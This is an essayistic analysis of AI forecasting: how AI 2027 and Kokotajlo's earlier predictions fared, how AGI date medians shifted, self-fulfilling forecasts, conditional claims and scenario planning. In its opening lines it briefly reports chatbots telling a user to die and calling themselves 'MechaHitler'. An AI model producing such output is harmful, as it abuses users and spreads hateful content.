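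One forecast was that there would be no more incidents as extreme as a chatbot telling a user to die, unless users provoked them. A chatbot later called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it, so whether the forecast failed is a matter of interpretation. The project called the incident a potential counterexample and left the question open.

Publishing the misses and a spreadsheet of the grades makes the exercise much more useful, since others can redo it. Paying outsiders to do the grading, as Karnofsky did for the science-fiction writers, would be better still. Naam has made one outside comparison, and its results are far less favorable. At an 80% success rate, the original *AI 2027* forecast has task lengths 111 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage on the company's own research, and 114 times as long as those at Google. AI could therefore meet the prediction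 about METR's tasks and still be much less useful at work than the scenario assumes.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published an earlier forecast of the next five years of AI, the blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Scott Alexander judged on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that, apart from some errors, it read like a reasonable history of the period. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

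The judge helped write *AI 2027*, so was not independent. Selection bias is also a problem, because people remember the post for its accuracy. If 100 people publish such scenarios and each has a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's skill, because many readers knew about it before they could know how it would turn out.

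The earlier success also covers only part of what *AI 2027* forecasts. A commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous jump after that. *What 2026 Looks Like* resembles the first story, the only part anyone has been able to grade.

### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

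| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the dates moved later, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the disaster he had predicted for 2027. They had compared the *most likely year* in the old forecast with the *median* in the new one, and the two can differ. If someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

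The two forecasters gave reasons for most of these changes. In August 2025 Kokotajlo largely agreed with *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had thought that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but it had not, and much larger training runs had produced no sudden jump. That summer Lifland moved his forecast later because of METR's trial and the corrections to the project's model. In April 2026 both moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

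The largest change in the forecasts came on 10 November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By then, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, mainly because METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

### Learning from evidence or protecting a theory

A forecaster can reasonably change a forecast, but a reader shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance but thinks they are equally likely to say 30% or 70% in a year. They should say 50% today, the average of the two.

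Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2022 and April 2025. If moves in each direction had been equally likely, five in the same direction would have had a 1 in 16 chance, so Lifland was probably reacting too slowly. Mowshowitz similarly says that many people who reacted to METR's report were only correcting their earlier failures to update. Some of the evidence was available sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier.

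Since mid-2025, the forecasters have moved their dates for superintelligence both earlier and later, with the later dates coming in the second half of 2025. This suggests that they are not defending a fixed belief that superintelligence is imminent.

Lakatos thought willingness to revise was not enough, and that a progressive program also has to predict something new that then happens. The project's most surprising prediction was that AI would soon greatly speed up AI research, with a 1.9-times speed-up in software research by the end of 2026. In February this prediction was the furthest behind schedule. By November, Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as putting AI's effect on overall progress five months ahead of the scenario. If they are right, this is the kind of success Lakatos had in mind. It would support the original scenario but not the newer model, which had given such a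 speed-up less than a 4% chance.

It is too early to give that credit. METR estimated a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.2 to 2.6. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to reach these figures, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence.

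In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings, now thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the speed-up as AI labor does. He had assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, but this would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models, which he found unbelievable. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

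The two companies may have had different experiences, so the OpenAI survey doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. But if the true speed-up is closer to 1.1 than to 1.7, the November revision was a mistake, and what Lakatos would have counted as a success was not one.

Critics can check the new dates. Apart from the adjusted model, Lifland and colleagues used several simpler methods, which predicted that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. If 2028 ends without one, all of those methods will have given dates that were too early, and another round of adjustments would make the forecasting look much more like a degenerating program.

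The forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, so forecasters can still excuse a failed forecast by saying that somebody did. The AI Futures Project adopted this condition for all its forecasts only in August 2026, and admitted that some of its forecasters had already been assuming it while its published material implied the opposite. Because the forecasters were not all predicting the same thing, nobody can grade the older forecasts quite fairly.

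### From four years to 2035 and beyond

A correct forecast supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories made the outcome seem unlikely. Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slower, more complicated change make much the same predictions about the period before very capable AI arrives. After Lifland objected, the writer softened the claim to say that the predictions do not diverge *much*.

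Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an intelligence explosion is coming. If believers and doubters both gave AI companies' revenue growth an 80% chance, then by Bayes' rule that growth should leave the reader at 30%. If believers gave a large research speed-up by late 2026 a 60% chance and doubters gave it 20%, confirming the speed-up should raise the reader's probability to 56%. So the disputed measurement at Anthropic matters more to claim B than all the successful predictions about revenue and computing power.

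Even that measurement would not show whether an AI that can automate AI research could quickly become better than experts at everything else. Tadepalli points out that many people who forecast later dates accept that AI may automate AI research but doubt this further step, because the AI would need data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings are not evidence against that doubt.

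Claim B's deadline is nine years away, which adds uncertainty because nearly all of the graded forecasts covered between a few months and four years. In Tetlock's long-range study, accuracy held up well over longer periods for forecasts about nuclear weapons but fell quickly for those about borders, and nobody knows which of these AI resembles. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030 and should help. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. This question will test an eight-year forecast about something much closer to claim B than a benchmark score is.

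These grades are almost no help in judging claim A. A good record on AI might support the view that machines will design better spacecraft than people can, but it would not show that a spacecraft can survive three million years between galaxies, or that anyone will pay to send it. A bad record would not count against the claim either, because whether a spacecraft can reach Andromeda does not depend on the dates in *AI 2027*. To build a relevant record, engineers would have to forecast smaller steps toward the journey, such as what share of its own parts a robot factory will be able to make by 2035, and let other people score the forecasts.

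## Allow for forecasts that change the outcome

If engineers forecast that robot factories will soon make most of their own parts, investors might read the forecast and fund robot factories. The forecast could then come true partly because the engineers made it.

Popper called this influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect. In the Greek myth, Oedipus's father hears that his son will kill him, so he abandons the baby. Oedipus therefore grows up without knowing his father and later kills him in a quarrel. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. Popper imagined a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. If traders believed the forecast, they would sell on the third day, and prices would fall a day early.

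The sociologist Robert Merton named the first kind the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because of a rumor that it is failing. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank can't pay them all because it has lent most of it out. For Merton, the belief had to be false at first. A forecast that would have come true anyway is not self-fulfilling, even if it made some people act.

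A forecast that changes the outcome can still be accurate. Let $p$ be the published probability and $f(p)$ the chance of the event once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if $f(p) = p$. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used this kind of reasoning to show that an accurate public prediction exists as long as people's reaction varies smoothly with the forecast. Suppose superintelligence by 2035 would have a 60% chance if nobody worried about it, but worry leads to restrictions, so that $f(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 30%, so the accurate forecast is 40%, which lowers the chance to 40%.

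Merton's bank is a harder case because its customers react suddenly. If the bank has a 5% chance of failing when the published forecast is below 50%, and a 95% chance when it is above, then 5% and 95% are both accurate forecasts. Whichever one the public hears first will get a good Brier score, so we can't tell from the score whether the forecaster understood the bank or influenced its customers.

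### Moore's law as a plan

Gordon Moore said in the 1990s that Moore's law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the law. The industry also used the law to coordinate its suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new machines to print the circuits, new materials and new design software, all made by different companies. A supplier that is two years early has no customers, while a late one delays everyone else. From 1992 the American chip industry published a roadmap of what suppliers had to achieve and by when, with a timetable taken largely from Moore's law. Companies in Europe and Asia later joined.

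Thorstad cites the industry's soaring research spending as a sign that ideas get harder to find, and it also fits this account. Competition and growing sales would have encouraged companies to spend more too, so nobody can say how much of the trend the roadmap caused.

Planning was not enough to overcome physical limits. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to run at 10 gigahertz by about 2011. But the chips became too hot, and speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz, even though the same industry had the same money and motives.

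The success of Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence for other extrapolations than it seems. It shows how long a trend can last when an industry agrees on the next step and pays whatever it costs. AI companies can coordinate this way on chips and power stations, but they can't write a similar roadmap for superintelligence unless they know which inventions it still requires.

### Money and calls to slow down

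James O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that forecasts of superintelligence are self-fulfilling. In his account, investors put in money because superintelligence seems near, researchers join the companies where they think the future is being built, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies, while other approaches to AI lose funds and people.

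This plausibly explains where money goes, but O'Sullivan doesn't estimate how much of the investment comes from forecasts and how much from sales of products that already work. Money also can't make a method succeed. Simon's 1965 forecast of machines that could do any human work helped raise hopes for AI, but in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that the field had not delivered what its researchers promised, and Britain cut funding for AI research.

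Forecasts can also lead people to try to prevent the predicted outcome. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending the scenario. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is openly a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

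So the same people now forecast that superintelligence will arrive early and campaign to prevent it. If governments follow their advice, the forecast will be wrong because governments believed it. But a government that reads the same forecast might speed up development for fear that a rival will get there first. Nobody has measured which reaction is stronger, so a reader can't correct claim B for these reactions by moving the date in one direction.

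### Does a condition leave a claim that can fail?

Forecasters usually deal with this problem by adding a condition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that the researchers in the 2023 survey had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used a stronger condition, that AI goes "as fast as is technically feasible". It thought this was more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

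A forecast that applies only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible can hardly fail, because that condition will almost certainly not hold. A company fails to meet it by spending a month on safety tests or waiting for permission to build a power line. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" is a better condition, though someone still has to decide what is substantial.

Who decides whether a forecast's condition held can greatly change the forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events an 80% chance and only ten happen. If the forecaster can say afterwards that the condition failed in seven of the ten misses, the record becomes ten out of 13, or 77%, and the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated.

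The forecaster could specify that a slowdown counts if a law, treaty or agreement between companies at least halves the computing power available to the leading AI company for six months or more, and name an outside panel to decide whether this has happened. The forecaster could also promise to extend the deadline by the length of any pause, so that a three-year pause would postpone the test instead of cancelling it.

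Even when a forecast states its condition precisely, the futures that meet it may be unrepresentative, because governments are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If nobody interferes, superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 with fast progress and a 10% chance with slow progress, or 45% on average. Now suppose governments impose a slowdown in half of the fast cases and none of the slow ones. Only a third of the futures without a slowdown then have fast progress, so superintelligence arrives by the end of 2035 in 33% of them, rather than 45%.

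Both numbers are correct, but they apply under different conditions. The 45% applies if nobody *could* slow AI down, and the 33% applies to the cases where nobody *does*. Only the 33% can be scored directly, so forecasters should say which kind of forecast they are making. They should also publish forecasts of earlier milestones, which people can check even if a later slowdown means the main forecast no longer applies.

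Claim B has no condition, so if a treaty delays superintelligence until 2040, the claim is false, however good the reasons for it were. None of these conditions deals with the self-fulfilling effect, because forecasters still count a result as a success even if their own forecast helped attract the funding for it.

### The charge that forecasts serve AI companies

O'Sullivan complains that the most vocal forecasters of superintelligence are the people building it. He argues that their warnings of catastrophe make them seem indispensable and their promises of a breakthrough justify enormous valuations, while the public hears less about present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers' every movement. He also thinks the usual forecast of five to 20 years suits the companies because it attracts investment and delays accountability.

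Some of his evidence is weak. He writes that the date keeps slipping, but between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. He says the companies' role as guardians requires minimal regulation, yet one of his examples is a 2023 American executive order that placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models, including a duty to share technical information with the government. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

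Grba, an artist and researcher, makes a similar charge against academic work. He describes an industry culture of "fake it 'till you make it", and argues that institutes studying AI's dangers help the industry spread its speculations. He adds that the technology sector has funded the study of threats to human survival. He makes a better argument when he objects that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the possibility of a superintelligent machine as obvious and doesn't explain how one would first emerge, because readers can check that criticism without judging anyone's motives.

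The standard reply to both writers is that a motive does not refute a claim. A drug company profits if its new drug works, but the drug may still work. A motive does affect how strongly someone's statement counts as evidence. Suppose a reader gives claim B a 30% chance, and a chief executive then announces that superintelligence is near. If the executive would say so 95% of the time when it is true and 90% when it is false, Bayes' rule raises the reader's probability only to 31%. The announcement is very weak evidence for claim B, though it does not count against it.

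The charge also applies to some forecasters more than others. Bengio, a university professor, gave the same range of 5 to 20 years, and the AI Futures Project wants companies to slow down. But campaigners have interests too. An early date makes a slowdown seem urgent, and if the slowdown happens, nobody will learn whether the date was right. O'Sullivan has an interest as well, since he wants public attention and money to go to other problems.

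A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who expect human-level AI to be far away have less reason to make a career in AI safety. A survey of that field will therefore tend to be biased toward early dates, even if everyone answers sincerely.

### Checks on bias

One check is to make forecasters risk their own money. On the EA Forum's page about *AI 2027*, a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against early dates, but admitted that this doesn't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will soon follow, since they would have no use for the winnings. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. Ignoring interest, those terms favor Yudkowsky only if the chance of extinction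 by then is above 50%, so a person who puts it at 20% should refuse. Bets of this size may make a blogger more careful, but they are too small to influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Another check is to ask people outside the companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that most experts on one panel did not expect superintelligence by the end of the decade, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years. We would see this gap if company heads exaggerate, but also if outsiders are too slow to notice progress, and the 2022 tournament gives some support for the second explanation.

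That tournament also had to motivate people to think hard about questions whose answers would not be known for decades. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, it gave prizes for good written reasons and used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. The weakness of this method is that it rewards agreement. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the experts' dates grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from one another, or they may just have guessed better where the others would end up.

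Registering predictions in advance has a better record in medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large trials funded by the American heart institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment had a significant benefit. Only two of the 25 published later did, after researchers were required to register in advance which result they would treat as the main one. Other things changed too, but the drop suggests how much freedom researchers had to pick a favorable result.

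In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited the public to register forecasts for the year, covering test scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. The project admits that its members may have unconsciously favored inputs to its own model that confirmed their views. They tried to choose the inputs without looking at the results, although Lifland looked at one simplified version first. Forecasters could remove that doubt by publishing their inputs before anyone runs the model.

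### Preparing without a date

Crow and Sarewitz would say that much of this effort is misplaced, because preparing for the future "obviously does not require accurate prediction". They listed what it does require, and Bostrom replied to each item. Besides his point about learning from experience, he argued that watching the present closely is useless unless we can learn something from it about what comes next. He also argued that choosing healthy, resilient institutions takes prediction, since we have to judge which kinds will cope with changes that haven't happened yet. He agreed that flexible plans are often wise and that reacting to events is sometimes better than following a detailed plan.

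The two sides are closer than they seem, because Crow and Sarewitz reject *accurate* prediction, while Bostrom shows only that we need *some* prediction. A city on a fault line can strengthen its buildings without knowing the date of the next earthquake, but it does need to know that earthquakes happen there, roughly how often, and how shaking makes buildings fail.

For superintelligence, Bostrom has the stronger case, because reacting works only if there is time to react. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within one year. A government that needs two years to pass a law and hire inspectors would risk acting too late if it waited for the Automated Coder before starting. Anyone who recommends waiting is also making a forecast, because they assume that the change will be slower.

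### What scenarios can do

When a forecast is too poorly supported to rely on, planners can still use it as a scenario. The oil company Shell made this method famous. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, asked managers to work through a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply. By the planners' account, Shell was better prepared than most of its rivals when Arab producers did so in October 1973. People remember this case because it went well, so we can't infer from it how often scenarios help.

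A set of scenarios can rule out bad plans even if nobody knows how likely each scenario is. Suppose a government estimates its total losses, in billions of dollars, under three plans:

| Plan | Superintelligence in 2030 | Superintelligence in 2040 | None before 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Pass a law but train no inspectors | 90 | 50 | 6 |
| Train inspectors now | 40 | 20 | 5 |

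The second plan is worse than the third in every column, so the government can drop it without a forecast. To choose between the other two, it needs a rough probability of superintelligence. Training inspectors is better on average if that probability is above about 11%, even if superintelligence always comes at the later date.

Writing a scenario also exposes gaps in its authors' thinking. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. CFG, a European think tank, had an independent group of experts criticize its AI scenarios as it wrote them.

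A detailed story can seem more probable than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would also break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Readers of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake, so planners should attach a probability to a scenario or say that they have none.

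*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan, makes no claim about what will happen, so it can't fail as a forecast, but it is detailed enough for critics to challenge particular steps. In a discussion of the plan, one commenter objected that controls on giant data centers would not be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Researchers could test that figure by checking how many past improvements came from small experiments, and the result would matter to the plan even if no government adopts it.
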